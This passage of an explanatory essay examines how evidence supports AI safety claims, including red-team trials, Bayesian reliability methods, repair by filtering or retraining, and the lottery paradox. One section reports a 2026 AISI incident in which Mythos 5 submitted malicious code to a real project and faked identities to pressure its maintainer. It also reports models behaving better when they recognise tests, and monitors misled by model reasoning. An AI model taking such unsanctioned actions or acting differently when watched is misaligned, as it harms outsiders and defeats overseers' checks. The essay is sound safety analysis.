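These formulas count a whole red-team campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If the expert's basic idea doesn't work on this model, most of a hundred variations on it will fail together. With the rates in the first row, one campaign that finds nothing shifts the odds by a factor of 9. Applying those rates to each of the hundred prompts would wrongly give a factor of 9^100, a number with 96 digits. Kaur counts a second campaign as a new trial only if it starts fresh, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first. Five such campaigns that all found nothing would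 shift the odds by a factor of about 59,000.

The same rule applies to successes, so if an expert finds a trigger and then produces twenty variations of it, the campaign has still succeeded only once. The number of attempts also changes what a success rate means. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) separates this from mistakes in judging the answers, because two rates based on different numbers of attempts can both be accurate and still measure different things.

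Outsiders usually hear only from searchers who succeeded. Suppose each of 1,000 people, working independently, has a 5 percent chance of finding a trigger in a dangerous model and a 0.5 percent chance in an acceptable one. A success by one person chosen in advance would multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by ten. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 succeeds is 99.3 percent even for the acceptable model, so learning only that somebody found a trigger provides almost no evidence of danger. The number of successes would be more informative, because the developer should expect about 50 from the dangerous model and 5 from the acceptable one. A company that pays outsiders for reports of triggers therefore needs to know how many people looked.

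### The chance that a model has no faults

The calculation with three harm rates started from a probability of one half that the model is perfect. Engineers who assess software for nuclear plants and vehicles have worked out what such a starting belief can support. In 1998, Bertolino and Strigini described two camps among these engineers. The "statistical" camp wants evidence from realistic tests that failures are rare, which for a language model corresponds to the rate claim. The "perfectionist" camp wants convincing signs that the software has no defects, which corresponds to the no-harm claim.

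*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines the two. It starts from the formula that Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give for the probability of getting through n uses without a failure:

P(no failure in n uses) = P₀ + (1 − P₀) × (1 − q)^n

P₀ is the probability that the software has no faults that could cause the kind of failure in question, and q is the probability of failure per use if it does have such faults. The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. A 99 percent probability that the software has no such faults therefore guarantees at least a 99 percent probability of no such failure over any period. This holds even for the hundreds of millions of flights that all the aircraft of one type may make, which no test program could show directly.

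An assessor still has to allow for the possibility that the software has faults, and usually doesn't know how likely each value is for q, the chance that faulty software fails on a given use. The conservative method assumes whichever possibility gives the worst prediction. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows that the worst case lies between the extremes. If faulty software failed on every use, a single successful test would prove that this software was not faulty, and if it almost never failed, the faults would hardly matter.

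In their example, a safety system has a 50 percent chance of being fault-free, and a fleet of cars runs it for a year without a failure. The probability of a second year without failure is then at least 83 percent. It is lowest if a faulty system would have a 41 percent chance of getting the fleet through a year without failure. If the initial probability that the system is fault-free is 90 percent, the minimum rises to 97 percent.

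The guarantee weakens quickly when it has to cover many more answers than were tested. A developer who starts from even odds and sees 10,000 harmless answers gets the same 83 percent for the next 10,000. One day of the service produces 10,000 times as many answers as the test, and for that day the guarantee is 50.03 percent, barely above the initial 50 percent. Rushby and colleagues suggest that aviation gets around this by "bootstrapping". A few aircraft fly for six months, and their record supports confidence in a somewhat larger fleet for the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that turns the idea into rules for introducing self-driving cars in stages.

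Clean operation also raises the probability that there are no faults, but only to the extent that the possible faults would have shown up. In the calculation above, that probability rose from 0.50 to 0.59, entirely because the test counted against a harm rate of one in 10,000. If the only alternative to a rate of zero had been one in a billion, it would have risen from 0.5 to 0.5000025.

Once someone finds a fault, P₀ drops to zero, and no later run of successes can raise it. In the simplest version of the method, the assessor has said nothing about how often faulty software fails, so the worst case is that it fails almost every time. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, confirm that the guaranteed reliability is then zero, however many successes came before. They reject the complaint that this is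 too pessimistic, because they think it shows how little the assessor had committed to.

Strigini and Povyakalo also defend this fragility. They write that when a product with a reputation for having no design faults fails, people normally withdraw and fix it, show that the cause lay elsewhere, or show that the fault rarely matters. The developer in the example can show that the fault rarely matters if they know the exact trigger and its frequency. But this requires an argument about rates, which can't be made from the probability of perfection alone. The assessor has to say in advance how bad the software might be if it isn't perfect. The three-rate calculation does this by allowing only two nonzero rates.

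Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied this richer version to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company is 90 percent confident, before road testing, that its cars are a hundred times safer than that. To be 95 percent confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, it needs 69 million miles without a fatality under the conservative method. The usual statistical method, which ignores prior confidence, requires 275 million. If the company starts with only 10 percent confidence, the conservative method requires 476 million.

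After one death, the company needs 3.88 billion miles of driving to support a stricter limit of 0.41 fatalities per 100 million miles. With no deaths, it would need about 186 million miles by the same formula, so one death multiplies the requirement by about 21. Someone who started by treating all fatality rates as equally likely would need only 1.15 billion miles after the death. The 3.88 billion figure is so high because Zhao and colleagues allow for the possibility that a car that met its safety goal would be almost perfect, with one fatality in a million billion miles. In that case, even one death is strong evidence that the car missed the goal.

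All of these results depend on a well-founded initial belief. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) would base it on how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out, after long use, to have no safety faults. Simple programs that shut down reactors may have a good record by this measure. Language models do not, given AISI's record of successful attacks, so a probability of one half that a model has no triggers is far too high. A developer who starts with a probability closer to zero loses little confidence when a trigger appears, but never had much support for the no-harm claim.

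### Whether the trigger defeats the tests

The trigger disproves the no-harm claim and can also weaken a claim that the harm rate is low. In the first table, the probability that the rate is below one in 100,000 falls from 0.89 to 0.73. The 10,000 harmless answers are still equally strong evidence, because they make a rate of one in 10,000 less probable by the same factor before and after the discovery.

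The trigger undercuts the tests only if it is a reason to think they were not working, for example because the judge overlooked harmful answers or the prompts did not come from ordinary use. Suppose the developer initially gives a 1 percent probability that the tests were broken and would have come out clean for any model. How much finding the trigger should raise that probability depends on how common the trigger is.

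| Frequency of the trigger | Chance that sound tests would miss it | Probability that the tests were broken |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 99.999% | 1.0% |
| One in 10,000 | 37% | 2.7% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.005% | 99.6% |

Sound tests would almost certainly have missed a trigger as rare as the one in the example, so missing it is no sign that anything was wrong with them. This is the best reply to the argument from the missed failure, but a developer who told customers that the clean result showed there were no triggers cannot use it, because that claim assumed the tests would find inputs this rare. If the trigger had instead occurred once in 1,000 queries, the developer would have had to conclude that the tests were almost certainly broken and withdraw the limit on the harm rate as well.

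Even a very rare trigger can undercut stronger evidence. Suppose an automated judge had reviewed a year of the service's traffic and flagged nothing. The trigger would have occurred about 36 times in that traffic, so either the judge can't recognize this harm or the logs are incomplete. The developer should stop relying on the year's monitoring to rule out harms of this kind.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show how doubts about the tests can grow even without a failure. In one of their examples, an assessor is 75 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, but also suspects that the test results may not be independent. As successful tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence in a looser limit, at most one failure in 10,000 uses, first rises and then falls. A very long run of successes begins to suggest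 that the test cases were too easy or that the testers were missing failures.

In a second example, the assessor is 70 percent confident that a nuclear protection system has no faults at all, and successful tests then never reduce confidence. This is because a perfect system would explain an endless run of successes as well as a faulty test would. Finding a trigger in an AI model rules out perfection, so a longer clean record before the discovery is stronger evidence that the test is faulty. This hardly matters for the developer's 10,000 prompts, because a harm rate of one in a billion explains the clean result about as well as perfection did.

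### When the trigger becomes public

So far the trigger's frequency has stayed at one in a billion. Once someone publishes it, people will type it in, some out of curiosity and some to cause harm. Not every resulting answer will cause harm, since a curious user who knows what to expect may just close the window. But the operating distribution will then also include inputs from users who want to do damage.

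As Strigini and Povyakalo point out, a failure rate depends on how often each kind of demand occurs, whereas freedom from faults does not, as long as the range of possible demands stays the same. A model without triggers would have nothing for anyone to publish. For a model that has them, the limit from the clean result continues to apply only to the part of its use that publication left alone. If a share s of queries now contains the trigger, and the rest have the same mix as before, then at 95 percent confidence:

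harm rate ≤ s + (1 − s) × 0.0003

If people send the trigger 100,000 times a day, s, its share of all prompts, is one in 1,000, and the upper limit on harmful answers rises from 30,000 a day to about 130,000. The added 100,000 comes from counting the trigger in the logs, while the 30,000 still comes from testing the original 10,000 prompts.

The rest of the mix may also change, because readers will try variations of the published string. Some of these may never have appeared in ordinary use, so the old sample provides no evidence of how the model answers them. Evidence from one set of conditions can lose much of its value even when the new conditions are easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a self-driving example in which adverse situations made up 14 percent of the old conditions and 9 percent of the new, yet 1,000 successful old scenarios could replace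 only about 120 new ones. Publishing a trigger makes conditions harder, because more of the inputs will be ones that people chose expecting them to cause harm.

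## Whether earlier tests count after the model is repaired

A developer who knows the exact trigger can repair the service by adding a filter or retraining the model. A *filter* is a separate program that refuses any query containing the trigger string. *Retraining* changes the model itself, adjusting its internal numbers until it answers the trigger harmlessly. The earlier tests remain much better evidence of safety after filtering than after retraining.

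### What a filter leaves alone

The 10,000 test prompts cannot have included the trigger, because it always causes harm and the developer saw none. A filter that blocks only that string would have left all 10,000 answers unchanged, so they are as good a sample of the repaired service as of the original. The limit of 3 in 10,000 still holds, and the filter prevents about 36 harmful answers a year. It does not block a misspelled version of the string, but it makes no other answer worse.

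A broader filter needs more checking. If the developer knows only that the trigger was a question about veterinary doses in a rare dialect, the filter might refuse every such question. The developer can run the filter over the 10,000 old prompts without using the model. If it refuses five of them, the other 9,995 answers still count, and the developer only has to judge whether the five refusals could do harm, for instance by leaving a sick animal untreated.

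### The premise that retraining needs

Retraining can change a model's answer to any prompt, so the earlier tests support a claim about the new model only if we also assume that its harm rate is no higher than the old model's on the same mix of queries. If that assumption is true, any upper limit on the old rate is also an upper limit on the new one.

Suppose the developer also tests the retrained model on 10,000 freshly drawn prompts, and it answers them all harmlessly. Without the premise that retraining did not raise the harm rate, only these answers count, and the upper limit on the new model's harm rate is 3 in 10,000. With it, both samples count, because if the new model's harm rate were high, the old model's would be at least as high, and both tests would probably have shown it. The limit then falls to 1.5 in 10,000.

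The premise is about the average harm rate, which may not be enough. Retraining could halve the harm rate for common questions and double it for rare ones. The service would then be safer overall but more dangerous for a customer who asks mostly rare questions. To apply the old evidence to a different mix of users, the developer would need the stronger premise that no kind of question became more dangerous.

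Even the weaker premise can be false without anyone noticing. If the repair removes a trigger that occurs in one query in a billion but makes the model harmful on one query in a million, the service goes from one harmful answer every ten days to 100 a day. A retest on 10,000 prompts would miss the new fault 99 percent of the time.

The developer can support the premise that retraining did not make harm more common by comparing the original and repaired models' answers directly. If the answers are identical for 99.99 percent of queries, with the random choices held fixed, the harm rate can have risen by at most one in 10,000. Nobody has to judge the answers, so the developer can compare millions. But retraining often changes the wording of harmless answers too, which makes this limit much higher than the rise that probably occurred. The developer can also use the record of similar repairs.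 If the developer has retrained models this way 50 times and harm never increased, the rule of three still allows up to about a 6 percent chance that it will increase next time.

### How vehicle engineers carry evidence across versions

Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem whenever they update the software, because they cannot easily repeat millions of miles of driving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes two extensions of conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method used for P₀, that address this problem. One uses safe operation before a change as evidence of safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. The other adds the assessor's earlier confidence that the software has no faults. With this method, the old record can strengthen safety claims when the new version has been driven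 little.

To apply the same approach to the example, suppose the developer is 95 percent sure that the old model's harm rate was at most 3 in 10,000, and wants to be 95 percent sure that the retrained model's rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If the developer is also 90 percent sure that retraining made nothing worse, the two beliefs guarantee only 85 percent confidence that the new rate is at most 3 in 10,000, because the 5 and 10 percent chances of error might not overlap. In the worst case, the remaining 15 percent falls on a harm rate just above 1 in 1,000, because an unacceptable model with that rate is the hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

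| Confidence that retraining made nothing worse | Guaranteed confidence before new tests | New harmless answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | None |
| 99% | 94% | 275 |
| 90% | 85% | 1,730 |
| 50% | 45% | 4,490 |

The usual calculation, which ignores the old model, requires 2,995 tests. A developer who is 90 percent sure of the premise therefore saves about 40 percent of the testing, and one who is 50 percent sure saves nothing by citing the old test. For a language model the saving is often small, since running a few thousand more prompts costs little. The old record matters more when the developer cannot repeat it, as with a year of user reports.

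### Retesting on variants

After retraining, the natural check is to send the old trigger again. A harmless answer shows that the training worked on that input. But the model would pass whether it had lost the whole tendency behind the harmful answer or had only learned to refuse that string. The likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is about 1, so the result gives almost no evidence about whether related inputs still produce harmful answers.

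A developer can use *held-out variants* to check whether the repaired model only memorised its training examples or learned something more general. The developer writes a set of inputs related to the trigger, trains the model on some of them and tests it on the rest. For the veterinary question, the variants might use other animals, drugs and dialects. If a model that had only memorised its training examples would fail on half of the held-out variants, it would have about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten of them. Passing all ten is therefore strong evidence that the model learned something more general. Passing ten close rewordings of one question would be much weaker evidence.

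If the repaired model gives no harmful answer on 30 independent held-out variants of the harmful input, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 10 percent, but only for variants the developer could have thought of. If the trigger is a random string, it may be unclear what counts as a variant. Someone who planted one string in the training data could also have planted a second that has nothing in common with it, and testing variants of the first would not reveal the second.

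### The July 2026 incident

Investigators retested both an original failure and variants of it after an incident at AISI, which was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

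In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

The failure was common in this setting, which is far from ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, which led the model to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. But unsanctioned actions also occurred in some runs with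 correct instructions.

AISI accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models and carried that decision over to newer ones. It acknowledges that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models became more capable.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted Mythos 5 from just before it submitted the malicious code, using a program to simulate the internet. They gave it a summary of its earlier steps and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. With all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked separately it usually answered that doing so would harm a real person. When the team also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

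Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in only 2 percent of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack. In a separate test with added evidence that the developers were real, it stopped in 5 percent.

AISI's team then tested eight models on 100 new simulated variants of the original situation. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and whether it also attacked in the replay.

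| Model | Attempts in new scenarios | Runs | Attacks in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 500 | Frequent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 300 | Left out of the main comparison |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 200 | Frequent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 500 | Frequent |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 500 | Frequent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 300 | Frequent |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 500 | Frequent |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 300 | None |

GPT-5.5 did not attack in 500 runs of the new scenarios but still attacked when placed in the original situation, possibly because the replay starts with an attack already under way, while in the new scenarios the model would have to start one. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, such as trouble creating an account, and seldom cited harm or the limits of the task. It might have attacked if it had met fewer obstacles,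 so its clean result is poor evidence that it respects those limits.

The results for OpenAI's models also count against assuming that a newer model is no worse than the one before it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than either of its two predecessors. Astra was a new model rather than a repaired one, so a developer who retrains a model to fix a single fault has better grounds for this assumption, but still needs to justify it.

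### Why newer models did better

Opus 5.5 passed both tests. Its 300 runs used each scenario three times, so the upper limit on its failure rate in such scenarios is between 1 and 3 percent, depending on how closely repeated runs of the same scenario agree. That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, and Anthropic and AISI explain it differently.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion that better training may have contributed. Anthropic gives evidence for this in a separate assessment of four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests. In one incident, Mythos 5 kept interpreting signs of the real internet as signs of a simulation. Anthropic measured how often models reasoned in this biased way, using a new evaluation that it had kept out of training. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did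 so least often, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the rate. In a simulated copy of that incident, these two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

AISI's investigators think the newer models may have recognised that someone was testing their conduct. In the new scenarios, Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. A model that thinks it is being judged may behave better than it would in use, so tests would understate the danger. The investigators distinguish this from a model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated, which could make tests overstate the danger, because a model that thinks nobody real is at risk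 may attack more readily than it would in use.

The problem seems to be growing. In Anthropic's audits, the model's recognition that it was being tested shaped at least one of its choices in 43 percent of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company does little to estimate how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

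Suppose two developers see a retrained model pass every run of a retest. Both know that an unrepaired model would fail 60 percent of runs, as Mythos 5 did, if it did not recognise the test. They disagree only about how likely it was beforehand that the model had been repaired, or that it was unrepaired but would recognise the test.

| Possibility | First developer, before and after | Second developer, before and after |
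|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 0.50 → 0.83 | 0.10 → 0.17 |
| Unrepaired, does not recognise the test | 0.40 → almost 0 | 0.40 → almost 0 |
| Unrepaired, recognises the test and behaves well only there | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.83 |

After ten clean runs, the first developer is 83 percent confident that the repair worked, and the second is 83 percent confident that it did not. Both have calculated correctly. The clean runs rule out the middle possibility but do not change how likely each developer thinks the other two are relative to each other, and a thousand more runs of the same test would not change that either.

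To settle the disagreement, they need evidence that would differ between a repaired model and one that recognises tests. They could look only at runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. If there were 100 of those and all were clean, the upper limit on the failure rate in such runs would be 3 percent. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it does, so the limit would be only as reliable as their method for detecting unwritten recognition. Replaying real conversations, as in Deployment Simulation, would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Anthropic's held-out evaluation has the same problem, because training could also have made the models better at recognising that evaluation.

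AISI is adding controls on what its test systems can reach on the internet. A blocked connection protects outsiders however the model interprets its situation, so it is more dependable than a filter that relies on the model's own reasoning. Anthropic found that monitors of the second type would have missed the worst of its four incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the real internet as a simulation.

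## If high probability is enough for justified belief

On the simplest account of justified belief, a person may believe a claim when its probability on the evidence reaches a fixed level. Philosophers call this the *threshold view*, or the Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley named for some remarks by John Locke. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, finds little agreement about the level except that it lies between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the developer adopts 0.95.

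A limit with 95 percent confidence does not meet this standard, because the 95 percent is not the probability that the limit holds. To get that probability, the developer needs a calculation that starts from prior probabilities, like the one with three harm rates. That calculation gave a probability of 0.73 to a harm rate of one in a billion and 0.27 to one in 10,000, after the clean result and the discovery of the trigger.

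### What a level of 0.95 justifies

The next answer is harmful with probability 0.73 × 0.000000001 + 0.27 × 0.0001, or about 0.00003, so it is harmless with probability 0.99997.

The model gives 100 million answers a day. At the lower rate, an average of 0.1 of them are harmful, and the chance of a day with none is e^(−0.1), or 0.905. At the higher rate, a day with none is practically impossible. The probability of no harmful answers today is therefore 0.73, the probability of the lower rate, times 0.905, or 0.66. Over a year, even the lower rate produces an average of about 36 harmful answers, and the chance of none is about one in 10 million billion.

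| Belief | Probability | Verdict at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The next answer will be harmless | 0.99997 | Justified |
| No answer today will be harmful | 0.66 | Not justified, and neither is the opposite |
| No answer this year will be harmful | Practically zero | Not justified, but the opposite is |

The same evidence therefore justifies believing both that the next answer will be harmless and that the service will cause harm this year. The developer is justified in believing that the next 2,060 answers, less than two seconds of traffic, will all be harmless, and that at least one answer in the next 27 days will be harmful. For periods in between, neither kind of belief is justified.

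The figure of 0.99997 applies when the developer knows nothing in particular about the query. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) discusses Hans Reichenbach's advice to base the probability of a single case on the narrowest class with suitable statistics. Suppose the developer knows that the trigger was a veterinary question in a rare dialect, that such questions make up one query in ten million, and that one in 100 of them is the trigger. When the next such question arrives, the probability of a harmless answer is at most 0.99. That passes a level of 0.95 but fails a level of 0.999.

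The last decimal places of the probability also depend on how confident the developer is in the tests. In *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Henry Kyburg warns against betting at 1,000 to one on a claim when one is only 99 percent confident in the statistic behind its probability. If there is a 1 percent chance that the tests were broken and hid a harm rate of one in 100, the probability that the next answer is harmless falls to 0.99987. The belief still meets a 0.95 threshold for justification, but the chance of harm is almost five times as high.

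### The lottery paradox

Kyburg showed in 1961 that the threshold view conflicts with other plausible rules about belief. A fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner illustrates the conflict.

1. A person is justified in believing any claim whose probability reaches the threshold.
2. Each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing, which is above the threshold.
3. A person who is justified in believing each of several claims is justified in believing all of them together.
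4. The person knows that one ticket will win.
5. Nobody is justified in believing both a claim and its denial.

The first two premises allow the person to believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on through ticket 1,000. The third, which philosophers call *closure under conjunction*, then allows the person to believe that every ticket will lose. But the person also knows that one ticket will win, and the fifth premise rules out believing both.

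Raising the threshold does not avoid the contradiction, because a larger lottery produces it again. Kyburg (2013) explains in *Probabilistic Acceptance* that with a threshold of 1 − ε, a lottery of 1/ε tickets is enough, so a threshold of 0.9999 leads to the contradiction with 10,000 tickets. Requiring a probability of exactly 1 would avoid it, but *What I Disbelieve* (2026) points out that the standard rule for updating probabilities can never lower a probability of 1. A developer who believed with probability 1 that the model had no trigger could not learn otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* adds that someone who assigned probability 1 to Millard Fillmore's having been the 13th US president should be willing to risk a million dollars on it to win one dollar.

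The paradox arises when the developer knows that a trigger exists but not which input it is. Suppose an investigator traces an injury to an answer the service gave last year but finds no record of the exchange. The developer then knows that at least one of the year's 36.5 billion answers was harmful. The probability that any particular answer in the log was harmless is still about 0.99997, so the developer may believe that it was. If justified beliefs can be conjoined, the developer may believe that all 36.5 billion were harmless, while knowing that at least one was not. The log may contain many harmful answers, whereas the lottery has only one winning ticket, but a single harmful answer is enough for the contradiction.

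### The preface paradox

In 1965, David Makinson described a similar puzzle about a writer who has checked every statement in a long book and is justified in believing each one. Because long books nearly always contain mistakes, the writer says in the preface that this one surely does too. The writer then believes every statement in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false.

A developer who checks a service piece by piece is in the same position. Suppose a team divides the service's use into 1,000 kinds of query and studies each until it is 99.5 percent sure that the kind contains no trigger. If the team's mistakes are independent, the probability that all 1,000 kinds are free of triggers is 0.7 percent. On the threshold view, the team is justified in believing each of its 1,000 verdicts and also in believing that at least one is wrong.

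The effect is large even when an argument has few parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a small piece of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. All seven components of this piece have to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, which Barrett and colleagues think would be very hard to reach when the judgments concern an uncertain future. They note that an argument might do better if several independent lines of evidence supported the same claim.

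The two paradoxes differ in the evidence for each belief. Someone who believes that ticket 47 will lose has only the odds as evidence, and the same odds apply to the winning ticket. The author, by contrast, has checked each statement against its own sources. Denying that the beliefs about tickets are justified may seem acceptable, but if the author's beliefs are not justified either, very few beliefs are.

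### Giving up conjunction

Kyburg himself drops the third premise. A person may believe that each ticket will lose without being entitled to believe that they all will, because the risk of error grows with every claim added. Silva describes twelve independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability that all twelve are true is about 0.28, so a rule that allowed someone to believe them all together would allow a belief that is probably false.

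Kyburg proves that if each of k claims has a probability of at least 1 − ε, the probability that all are true is at least 1 − kε, whether or not the claims are independent. In the example, ε is about 0.000027 for a single answer, so the developer can combine about 1,860 answers and still be guaranteed a probability of at least 0.95 that none is harmful. The actual limit of 2,060 is a little higher because harmful answers are not independent when the harm rate is unknown. They would mostly occur together, at the higher rate.

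The most serious objection is that people use beliefs as premises, usually several at a time. Without the conjunction rule, a developer could be justified in believing every premise of a valid argument that a model is safe, but not its conclusion. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) shows that threshold beliefs satisfy the conjunction rule exactly when they include everything that follows from them. The developer would also hold a set of beliefs that could not all be true. People who discover such an inconsistency normally look for the false belief and give it up.

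Kyburg replies that a valid argument commits someone to its conclusion only if they accept all its premises together, not just each one separately. He adds that scientists already accept inconsistent beliefs. They can be sure that any given measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations, and just as sure that at least one in a set of a thousand is not. They have no reason to throw out any particular measurement. The threshold view also never leads them to believe a single self-contradictory statement, since such a statement has a probability of zero.

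This reply is convincing for safety claims, because the conjunction rule would let a developer mistakenly infer from 36.5 billion separate beliefs that the whole year was free of harm. The drawback is that a long safety argument needs a check on its total risk of error as well as on each step.

### Giving up lottery beliefs

Other philosophers keep the conjunction rule and reject the first premise. If someone believes that a given ticket has lost only because the odds against it are long, they say this *lottery belief* is not justified. *Lottery judgments* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2018) lists Dana Nelkin, Jonathan Sutton, Martin Smith and Declan Smithies among them. They accept that a ticket holder may justifiably believe the ticket has *very probably* lost. By the same reasoning, the developer could justifiably believe that the next answer will very probably be harmless, but not that it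 will be harmless.

Most people seem to think that high probability is enough for justified belief. Ebert and colleagues report that in earlier surveys by John Turri and Ori Friedman, about 90 percent of participants denied that someone could know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket had lost, but about 80 percent said the person could justifiably believe it. Sutton attributes this view to people often saying "believe" when they mean "believe probable", and so not noticing the difference between the two claims.

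A case about buses makes it more attractive to say that justified belief takes more than high probability. A bus hits a parked car at night. In one version, the blue company runs 90 percent of the buses in the area. In the other, the blue and red companies run equal numbers, but a witness who is right 90 percent of the time says the bus was blue. The probability that the bus was blue is 0.9 in both versions, yet Lara Buchak argues that only the witness's report justifies believing it. Courts make a similar distinction when they refuse to convict on statistics alone. The threshold view must treat the two versions alike, and dropping the conjunction rule does not help because the case involves no conjunction.

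Excluding lottery beliefs without excluding almost everything else is difficult. One simple rule is to accept any probable claim that is consistent with the claims already accepted. Kyburg shows that which claims the rule accepts then depends on the order in which someone considers the tickets. A developer who knew that one answer in last year's log was harmful, and went through the log from the start, would accept that each answer was harmless until only the last one was left. The developer would then have to conclude that the last answer was the harmful one.

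More careful rules, by John Pollock, Sharon Ryan and Igor Douven, let a high probability justify belief unless a defeating condition holds. In Douven's version, a claim is defeated if it belongs to a set of probable claims, each of which stops being probable if all the others are true. This rules out believing that a given ticket will lose a 1,000-ticket lottery, because if the other 999 lose, that ticket must win. Kevin Korb found that it also rules out nearly every other belief. Take any claim that is probable but not certain, such as "the logs were copied correctly". For each ticket, form the statement "either the logs were not copied correctly or this ticket will lose". These statements are all very probable, but together with the claim about the logs they imply that every ticket will lose. The claim about the logs therefore meets Douven's condition, and so does any other probable claim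 that is not certain.

Another proposal is that a justified belief needs a *stable* probability. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) defines this as a probability that stays above the threshold given any new evidence that does not logically rule the belief out. The belief that ticket 1 will lose fails this test, because its probability would fall to one half on learning that the winner was ticket 1 or ticket 2. Stable beliefs can be conjoined safely, but the requirement is very strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a doctor who thinks a patient will survive exactly one month with probability 1/2, two months with probability 1/4, and so on, halving each time. The probability that the patient will die within a year is above 0.999, but under this requirement the doctor may not believe it, because if the patient survived into the twelfth month, the chance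 of surviving beyond it would be one half.

*What I Disbelieve* instead favors *ranking functions*, which grade how strongly a person disbelieves something. The claim that at least one of several things happened gets the same grade as the least disbelieved of them. So a developer who disbelieves, of each answer, that it was harmful must also disbelieve that any answer was harmful. Once the developer knows that some answer was harmful, there must therefore be at least one answer they don't believe was harmless. If nothing distinguishes the answers, the developer doesn't believe of any particular answer that it was harmless.

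Defenders of this solution can reply that these proposals fail because they use only probabilities, while the difference depends on the kind of evidence. Buchak draws this conclusion from the bus example, and Smith's own criterion is whether an error would need a special explanation. The reply explains why Korb's example need not exclude the belief about the logs, which someone may have checked. But if the harm rate is the only evidence, the reply leaves the developer without a justified belief that the next answer will be harmless.

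### Keeping only degrees of belief

A more radical solution is to stop asking what the developer may believe. Richard Jeffrey expected talk of probabilities and the values of outcomes to replace talk of belief entirely. Mark Kaplan challenged anyone who disagrees to show what a rational person would lose without outright belief. This approach avoids the paradox because the developer only assigns probabilities, 0.99997 to each answer being harmless and practically zero to a year without harm, and decides whether to run the service by weighing the expected harm against the benefits.

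Kyburg objects that science and engineering depend on accepting statements outright. An engineer designing a product takes the strength of a material as given, although the published figure could be wrong. The developer likewise calculated 0.73 and 0.27 by taking it as given that the prompts were random draws and that all 10,000 answers were harmless. If those statements also need probabilities, so does the evidence for them, and nobody has time to work them all out.

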